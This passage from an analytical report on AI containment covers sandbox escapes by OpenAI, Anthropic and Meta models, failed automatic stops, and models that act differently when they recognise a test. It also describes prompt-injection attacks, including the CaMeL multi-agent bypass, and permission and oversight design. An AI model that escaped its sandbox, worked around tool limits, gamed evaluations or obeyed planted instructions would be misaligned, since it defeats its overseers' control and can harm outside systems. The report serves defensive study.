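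The October announcement mostly described a policy OpenAI was already following. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says it spent several months removing its models' live internet access and building an "offline world" for them. The model that reached the internet in September was already supposed to be working offline.

Anthropic's rule may leave a gap because it applies to evaluations. Southern describes a case in which one of the company's researchers was using Mythos 5 for internal work when the model queried a state agency's database without paying the usual fee. A ban on live access in evaluations would not necessarily have prevented this. Anthropic says it is still reviewing records of internal use, training and tests.

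Both companies decide for themselves when to reconnect their models. Engadget notes that OpenAI has not said what improvements would be enough. Anthropic's condition is also hard for outsiders to check, since a monitor might look reliable only because nothing has tested it severely. A published threshold would help, such as the share of planted escape attempts that a monitor must catch.

### The failure on 20 September

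OpenAI's September incident began with a routine training task in which a model had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a public blog post. The model could search only stored pages, and the search tool returned irrelevant results. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* describes how the model then looked for another source and eventually reached a public chatbot on the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the model sent the chatbot at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France. The report mentions no damage to the chatbot or its owner.

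OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack within another three minutes. But a system that should have automatically stopped the run failed. The model kept running for about two and a half hours after the alert, until somebody stopped it by hand, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

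The total time online was therefore about two hours and 45 minutes, compared with 15 minutes if the automatic stop had worked. An agent that acted every ten seconds could take about 990 actions in that time, compared with 90 in 15 minutes. The delay did little harm because the agent was asking a chatbot simple questions, but an agent trying to publish malicious code could have done far more harm.

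The reviewer responded quickly, but this made little difference because acknowledging the alert didn't stop the run. The reviewer may have assumed that the automatic system had already acted. A safer arrangement would stop the run as soon as the alert went off and require a person to restart it. False alarms would then waste computing time, but this wouldn't affect anyone outside the company.

OpenAI had allowed the run on the basis of a safety case, a written argument for why a system is safe enough to operate. It rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and detection was not enough without a working way to stop the model. The reward signal in training also penalised what the model did, as OpenAI intended. But a penalty comes after the action and can only make a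 model less likely to repeat it, so while a model is still learning, an outside barrier has to work on the first attempt.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would never resume training that model. It also paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. It restarted this other work on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, though the pause may have been slightly shorter because OpenAI decided on it after stopping the first run. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, told Bloomberg that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or put a "Band-Aid" on the problem and restart quickly.

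In later tests, OpenAI's agents found further weaknesses, but no easy way to reach the internet without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI now designs its environments assuming that an agent will make sustained and sophisticated attempts to get out, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. It has also set aside computing power to keep attacking its own defences. This is sensible because an environment that was secure against one model may not be secure against the next.

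### What disconnection costs

Even partial isolation is expensive and slows research. After the July intrusion, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using online tools on its research computers. It then had to examine each kind of work separately before letting it resume. In August, the company said that stricter standards for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

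An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X that keeping models offline is difficult partly because thousands of researchers build, change and test training environments that use many different tools and resources, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports. A change that is harmless in one project may open a connection in another. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the engineer was tired of being told simply to unplug the models, but still considered secure sandboxes a tractable problem.

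Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a non-profit that develops standards for controlling AI, told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean stationing research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. A researcher in San Francisco could no longer log in to check an experiment. Adler doubts the security benefit would justify this burden for a company that did it alone.

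Adler does take the danger to outsiders seriously. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, he compares the July intrusion to a new aeroplane that falls during a test flight on people who weren't passengers. His doubts about cost apply much more to an air gap than to OpenAI's approach, which still lets researchers connect to the training computers from elsewhere. That makes OpenAI's approach cheaper, but it leaves more connections to secure.

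Keeping a model offline may also make its training worse. OpenAI accepts that live access is useful for teaching a model to browse. Real websites change their layouts, run out of stock and log people out halfway through an order, and a developer has to imitate all this for a model to learn from it offline. Missing pages will also make some tasks impossible. If a task needs eight particular pages and the developer has saved 95% of such pages, all eight will be available only about 66% of the time (0.95^8).

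Missing pages could also make isolation harder to maintain. The model in the September incident looked for another source after its search tool failed, and agents in several of the earlier incidents went outside their limits when they couldn't finish a task properly. An offline web with many missing pages would often put models in that position. Developers could reduce the risk by removing tasks whose answers aren't in the stored pages, or by rewarding a model for reporting that it can't find the answer. Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions on their tools.

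Keeping AI systems off the live internet also has a drawback for safety research. Mythos 5 has already mistaken the real internet for a simulated one. If every website a model sees in training is a copy, the model could learn to expect copies and treat a real company's website as part of an exercise. Nobody knows how strong this effect would be. Developers could test for it by checking whether a model acts more carefully when it has good evidence that a site is real.

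These drawbacks are harder to accept when competitors stay connected and may train better browsing agents. Breaches also set companies back, as when OpenAI lost days of training in September and abandoned a model. But a company can hope to avoid a breach, while it faces the drawbacks of isolation every day.

Restrictions at two companies also don't cover models built elsewhere. In August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems because of a similar testing error, according to InfoCom. A model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI got past the limits of a test environment and copied answers from GitHub. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, and the open letter asks for an international body to set standards for containing these models. The White House has directed AI companies to secure their systems,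 according to IANS.

Vaughan would instead take the possible targets off the public internet, namely power grids, water systems, air traffic control and a few other services where a stranger who took control could endanger many lives. This would protect them from every company's models and from human attackers, who hit more than thirty small water systems in Minnesota in July without AI. He answers the objection that private networks cost too much by saying that power companies own so much unused optical fibre that they rent it out. His plan would do little for ordinary companies such as Hugging Face, which have to be online to serve their customers. It also requires operators to keep AI out of the isolated networks, because isolation doesn't protect a network from an AI already inside it.

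### From offline training to online work

Developers that train a model offline usually intend to sell it for online work. OpenAI, for example, builds many of its recent models to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use applications for customers. Keeping a model offline protects outsiders during training, but after release the same model may have access to a customer's accounts and use a real browser to visit live third-party websites instead of stored copies.

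Good behaviour offline is useful evidence, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often "metagame", meaning that they reason about the test itself as well as the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect a model to behave best when it knows it is being checked. One explanation is that the models guessed the test's purpose and acted accordingly.

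For one kind of behaviour, the study found that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test helped to compare models even though it gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour. The same might not hold for other kinds of behaviour or for newer models. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers have to keep improving their imitation websites to get equally informative results.

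More realistic test websites would also not solve the problem of rare failures. If a model did something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of missing it (0.99999^10,000). A public product that handled a million tasks a day would produce about ten such failures daily. Attackers would also adapt to the released model by writing new pages, and a collection saved before the release could not include them.

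Cyber filters would block some of these failures, and customers might notice others. A developer could also introduce live access gradually, with a few approved sites and close monitoring before the public release. If the developer instead keeps the model offline until release, the model will first encounter real websites while working for customers.

Customers can keep some of the isolation if their work doesn't depend on current information. A law firm that wants summaries of old court decisions could restrict ChatGPT to stored pages and lose very little. A travel agent who needs today's fares would have to allow a live connection and limit what the assistant may do with it.

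## Limits on permissions, data and device control

A travel agent's AI assistant that only needs to look up fares should not be able to buy tickets. Security engineers call this least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the permissions its current task needs.

Software outside the model has to enforce limits on what an AI system can access and control. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed in July, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but nothing blocked the connection. Wibowo and Polyzos also conclude that instructions in a prompt can't secure an agent without outside checks.

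### Five restrictions at the water utility

| Restriction | At the utility | Error it stops | Error that gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The assistant can order from approved suppliers but can't cancel contracts | Cancelling the phosphate that protects old pipes | Ordering the wrong amount from an approved supplier |
| Read-only access | It sees stock levels and chlorine readings but can't change anything | Any wrong order or dose it would have made itself | Bad advice that staff follow |
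| Short-lived credentials | Its login expires after an hour | A thief using a login stolen last month | A thief who acts within the hour |
| Spending cap | It can spend $5,000 a day in total | Buying a year's supply of bleach at once | A harmful action that costs nothing |
| Human approval | A manager confirms new payees and cancellations | Payments diverted to a stranger, if the manager checks the account | Anything the manager approves out of habit |

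The assistant could get around a cap on single orders by splitting a large purchase into small ones, which a cap on the daily total would prevent. A daily cap of $5,000 would still allow more than $1.8 million a year, so the utility would also want a monthly cap. A lack of money can block other plans too, though Mythos 5 got around this by finding a free service.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen login works. A login that lasts a year, if stolen at a random moment, will work for another six months on average, while one that lasts an hour will work for another 30 minutes.

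An agent can also do more than its user wanted without exceeding its permissions. Software practitioners described this in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how they make permission decisions. For example, an assistant with permission to edit orders might reorder bleach as asked and then change the delivery dates of five other orders. According to the study, agents also look for other ways to proceed after someone denies a request. The utility should therefore treat repeated denials as a warning and have a person check what the assistant is trying to do.

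### The arithmetic of approval

Human approval seems to be the most flexible of these restrictions, because a person can judge cases that no rule foresaw. Its cost is easy to calculate:

review time per day = requests per day × seconds per review

The purchasing assistant takes 3,000 actions a year, or about 12 per working day. If a manager spends two minutes on each, the reviews take 24 minutes a day. The pump controller changes the dose every ten minutes, so it sends 144 requests a day. At one minute each, reviewing them takes almost two and a half hours, and someone has to be awake all night to answer them. An operator who spends five seconds on each request needs only 12 minutes a day, but can't check much in five seconds.

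According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, which suggests that many approve by habit. The figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. To measure whether users are paying attention, researchers have to include prompts that a careful person would refuse.

Anthropic ran such a test, and the software vendor Hyrax reports the results. Testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not fall over time. Anthropic sells the product that uses this classifier, so an independent replication would be valuable. The classifier may also perform worse in unusual situations, such as the research model's attack on outside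 systems, where automatic mode would have denied few of the actions.

People did better in a randomised experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who reviewed an agent's actions case by case refused 142 of the 238 that went beyond their instructions, or about 60%. Each person saw only seven such actions, which may have left less time for habits to form. Other participants wrote rules in advance for what the agent could do, which could spare them constant prompts. Among the first 94 people in the analysis, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 10 to 40).

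At the water utility, the pump controller would make about 53 harmful adjustments a year. If the operator caught 17% of them, about 44 would still reach the pumps. If the operator caught 5%, about 50 would. A trained operator may judge a chlorine dose better than the testers judged computer commands, but reviewing 144 requests a day would be tiring.

Asking less often can therefore be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a mathematical model of reviewers who tire, not an experiment on people. Suppose software sends the operator only the five strangest pump changes each day, and these include 60% of the harmful ones. If the operator, asked so rarely, catches half of those harmful changes, that stops 30% of all harmful changes. Asking about every change would stop 5% if the operator did as badly as the tired testers.

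### What to show the person who approves

An approval request may also leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and in 31 of them the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but the user can't see what the program will delete.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. For example, a manager would have no reason to object to one order for $400 of bleach, but would object to 12 such orders in a row if their total exceeded the amount that requires a signature.

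A plan for the whole task would show those orders together. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts, and infers that they read plans carefully and click through prompts. Plans may also contain more to disagree with, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the manager could review a week's orders in ten minutes and leave the routine ones to the assistant.

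Several companies are adding this kind of oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes systems in which people review plans, change a proposed action before it runs or redirect an agent during a task. Amazon's service for building agents, for instance, can prompt a person to confirm an action or hand control back so that the person can correct the details. Some systems also flag irreversible actions, which would let the utility's manager spend more time reviewing the cancellation of a phosphate contract than a new delivery date that she can change back tomorrow.

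### Meta's Rule of Two

Another way to reduce the number of approvals is to build agents that can't do the worst damage by themselves. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
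- it can change things or communicate externally

If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's three conditions for stealing data, but widened it to cover damage too. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and controls a pump has all three of Meta's properties because it can change the dose, even if it can't send data out and so doesn't meet Willison's conditions.

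The water utility could comply in several ways. Its purchasing assistant might read only price lists that staff have checked, which removes the untrustworthy input. A separate research assistant might browse the open web without a login to any of the utility's systems. A third might read both supplier pages and internal stock records but only draft orders, which a person would have to send.

An agent can also change its configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. A planted instruction could still distort the agent's answer, but couldn't make it send the files to anyone.

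Meta doesn't claim that the rule prevents mistakes. A pump controller that reads only its own chlorine analyser satisfies the rule but can still mistakenly multiply a dose by ten. Meta also acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Such weaknesses in human approval matter because the rule relies on supervision for the agents with the most access, where an attack would do the most harm.

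### Separating instructions from data

A more technical approach keeps text written by strangers away from the part of the system that decides what to do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested and extended one such design, called CaMeL. This is how it would work if the utility's manager asked for a supplier's latest bleach price.

1. A planning model reads the manager's request and a description of the available tools, but no web pages. It writes a short program that opens the supplier's page, finds the price and reports it to the manager.
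2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and extracts the price.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It tracks where each piece of data came from and can block forbidden uses, such as sending private records to an unknown address.

If the page contains a hidden instruction to email the utility's stock records to a stranger, the second model may be misled by it but can't send email. The planning model never sees the instruction, so the instruction can't cause it to add an email step to the program.

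Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can fail when several agents work together. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague. One agent retrieved the details from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent's planning model mistook the planted text for part of the user's instructions, so the agent also emailed the details to an outsider. The researchers' extended version of the protection sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

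They tested five models from different companies, each on 949 attacked tasks. The table also shows the drop in performance on ordinary tasks, measured in a separate test of multi-step professional work.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Loss of completed tasks, all five models | Loss, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL for each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
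| Extended version | 0.0% | about 25 points | about 14 points |

The average combines very different results for different models. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may still need protection, because the test used fixed attacks. The researchers warn that people who adapt their attacks to a model have beaten every leading model in larger tests. CaMeL depends less on the model's learned ability to recognise attacks, so it should protect better against attacks with new wording.

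*SPA* (2026) describes a related design that reduces task completion even more. It makes a plan first and then restricts where untrusted data can go. None of 949 attacks succeeded with these restrictions, compared with four without them, but the share of completed tasks fell from 53% to 29%. The restrictions stopped about half of all attempts at a task, typically because the plan used information from an untrusted source in a more sensitive tool. A purchasing assistant has to do this whenever it copies a price from a supplier's page into an order.

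These designs cannot verify that the data are true, either. If a supplier's page gives the wrong concentration for its bleach, the program will pass on the wrong number. A page can also affect which step comes next if the program already contains a choice, such as buying from another supplier when the first is out of stock.

### Limiting access without agreeing on capabilities

Many proposals for controlling AI depend on knowing how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that operators and governments can act without knowing that threshold. Some of the definitions of "loss of control" they reviewed require a superintelligent system, while others require only a sufficiently capable one. The definitions also differ on whether people could regain control.

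The report therefore distinguishes three degrees of loss of control by how many people an event affects, how badly, and how hard it is to stop. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. A purchasing assistant that orders the wrong chemical would normally cause a deviation, but one that disabled a region's water supply might cause a bounded loss of control.

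Stix and colleagues think researchers don't yet understand well enough how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to these outcomes. They concentrate instead on what surrounds the model, which an operator can inspect and change now:

- **Deployment context:** what the system is for and where it runs. The operator should ask whether the setting is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to other systems.
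- **Affordances:** the operator should ask whether the task needs each one, and consider every action it would make possible.
- **Permissions:** the operator should grant the minimum, and weigh the benefits of any further permission against the loss of human oversight.

The water utility could apply this before it next buys software. Drinking water is a high-stakes setting. The assistant doesn't need access to the pumps to compare prices, and it can do its job without permission to cancel contracts. The utility can make these decisions without a threshold for dangerous capability.

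The risk from a given set of permissions still depends on what the model can do. An email account gives little power to a model that can barely write a letter, but much more to one that can open accounts, rent computers and deceive a software maintainer. Installing a better model therefore increases the risk even if the permissions stay the same. The operator would need to repeat the review for each new model, and would need some knowledge of its capabilities.

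The Playbook argues that limits are unlikely to last by themselves, because economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give more capable systems broader access in more important settings. Eventually, some systems will have enough capability and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong, which the Playbook calls a "state of vulnerability". The trigger could be a system with the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction, so giving AI systems the right goals would not remove the danger. The Playbook recommends emergency plans, testing against specific threats, and monitoring for as long as the vulnerability lasts.

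### Why users give systems more access

Some users of existing products already accept the risk of automatic approval to save time. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved actions that the system approved automatically, for example because the user had switched off permission prompts. Users who leave prompts on may face hundreds of requests in a session. Because all 290 are reports of harm, they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval goes wrong.

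Suppliers have reasons to encourage users to let agents act without approval prompts. Anthropic has made Claude Code's automatic mode the default for most of its subscription plans, and says that business customers who adopt it complete about 25% more code changes. Automatic approval isn't necessarily less safe than asking a person, given how few dangerous commands the testers caught. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt their agents more often. Some of these users may be replacing a poor form of supervision with a better one. The danger is greater for users who remove the prompts and don't watch what the agent does.

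An AI system could also ask for more access. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it, but accurate information might be enough. For example, the water utility's assistant could tell the manager that she spends two hours a week approving orders and has never rejected one. None of the persuasion experiments described earlier tested a request like this.

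Software that adjusts permissions based on past approvals could make the problem worse. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts when they were tired or short of time. A system that learned from those clicks would count them as real consent and ask for permission even less often.

The objection is a good reason not to leave these decisions to whoever uses the assistant every day. The utility could require someone who doesn't work with the assistant to approve any new permission, and make each one expire after three months unless somebody renews it. This would slow down a persuasive assistant or an impatient manager. It would do little if the whole organisation wanted to save money, because the approver would face the same pressure.

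### Standards and guidance for devices

Operators who let an AI system control physical equipment need limits suited to that equipment. In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber-security agencies and several partners published guidance on using AI in operational technology. They advise operators to consider whether AI suits a task before connecting it, and to keep people responsible for safety. The guidance is advisory, so utilities are not legally required to follow it.

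Companies are making it easier to connect AI systems to physical devices. In 2026, Anthropic released a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate laboratory and factory equipment. Setting up such equipment usually takes weeks or months, and Anthropic says the standard reduces this to hours or minutes. Each device gets a driver, software that translates simple commands such as "read" to get a temperature or "write" to set one. The driver also produces a file describing the device, including the safety limits it will enforce. The manufacturer of a heavy robot arm, for instance, could limit the speeds and angles an AI system may use, according to TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

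Separating read access from write access is a good way to apply least privilege, the principle that a system should have only the permissions its task requires. A water utility could let its AI assistant read the chlorine analyser but block every command that would change the dose. A limit enforced by a device driver is still software, however, so it can't replace an independent interlock.

The standard also lets an agent write a program that runs several devices without the agent reasoning at each step. In one test, Claude learned to align a laser by making small adjustments and watching the result through a camera, then wrote a script that aligned it with a single command. A person could review the script once instead of approving hundreds of movements, but would have little time to intervene after it started.

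Anthropic says Claude's understanding of physical objects still requires expert oversight. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to see that the foam, not a software bug, had caused the errors. Anthropic and its partners plan to build more safety evaluations during the preview, before anyone can download the standard freely.

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme example of a device that people might refuse to let AI control. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. This was a political statement, with no inspections or penalties, and it doesn't specify how far AI may shape the information those humans receive. It also gives little protection against an AI system that deceives those people or seizes the weapons, two of the routes to nuclear war that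 RAND considered.

### What the law requires

Few laws directly require such limits. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven include binding requirements to make systems stoppable. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when a system may resume.

The European Union's AI Act is the most relevant binding law for the water utility. The Act treats AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Such systems must allow effective human oversight, including a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a safe halt. Perez points out that the Act doesn't settle who may stop a system, when, or what counts as a safe state. These rules would probably cover an AI system that protects the water by controlling the chlorine dose, but not one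 that only compares bleach prices.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A separate EU regulation on machinery will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers of some high-risk machinery will then no longer be able to certify their own compliance. TNW suggests that a Model Hardware Standard file that limits a robot arm's speed could count as a regulated safety component.

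The United States has relied mainly on voluntary promises. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor models and prevent unintended access to technical systems; a team that checks the controls; an external auditor; and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, although President Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for some of the steps, according to CNA (2026).

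| Date | Who | What they must do or have promised | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The six accord companies | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls | No |
| 20 January 2027 | Makers of machinery sold in the EU | Meet new rules on AI-based safety functions | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | The six accord companies | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and aim for a first board committee review | No |
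| 2 December 2027 | Those who supply or use high-risk AI in EU critical infrastructure | Meet the AI Act's duties | Yes |

The US government can also impose binding restrictions through export controls. On 12 June 2026, it used them to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and didn't fully restore access until 1 July. The order restricted who could use the models but didn't limit which accounts or machines the models could reach.

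The accord comes closer to addressing that question because it covers models that gain unintended access to other systems. It protects much less when the owner grants the access on purpose. An American water utility that connected an assistant to its pumps would not be a party to the accord, and the assistant's supplier could meet every milestone without anyone checking which commands the assistant is allowed to send.
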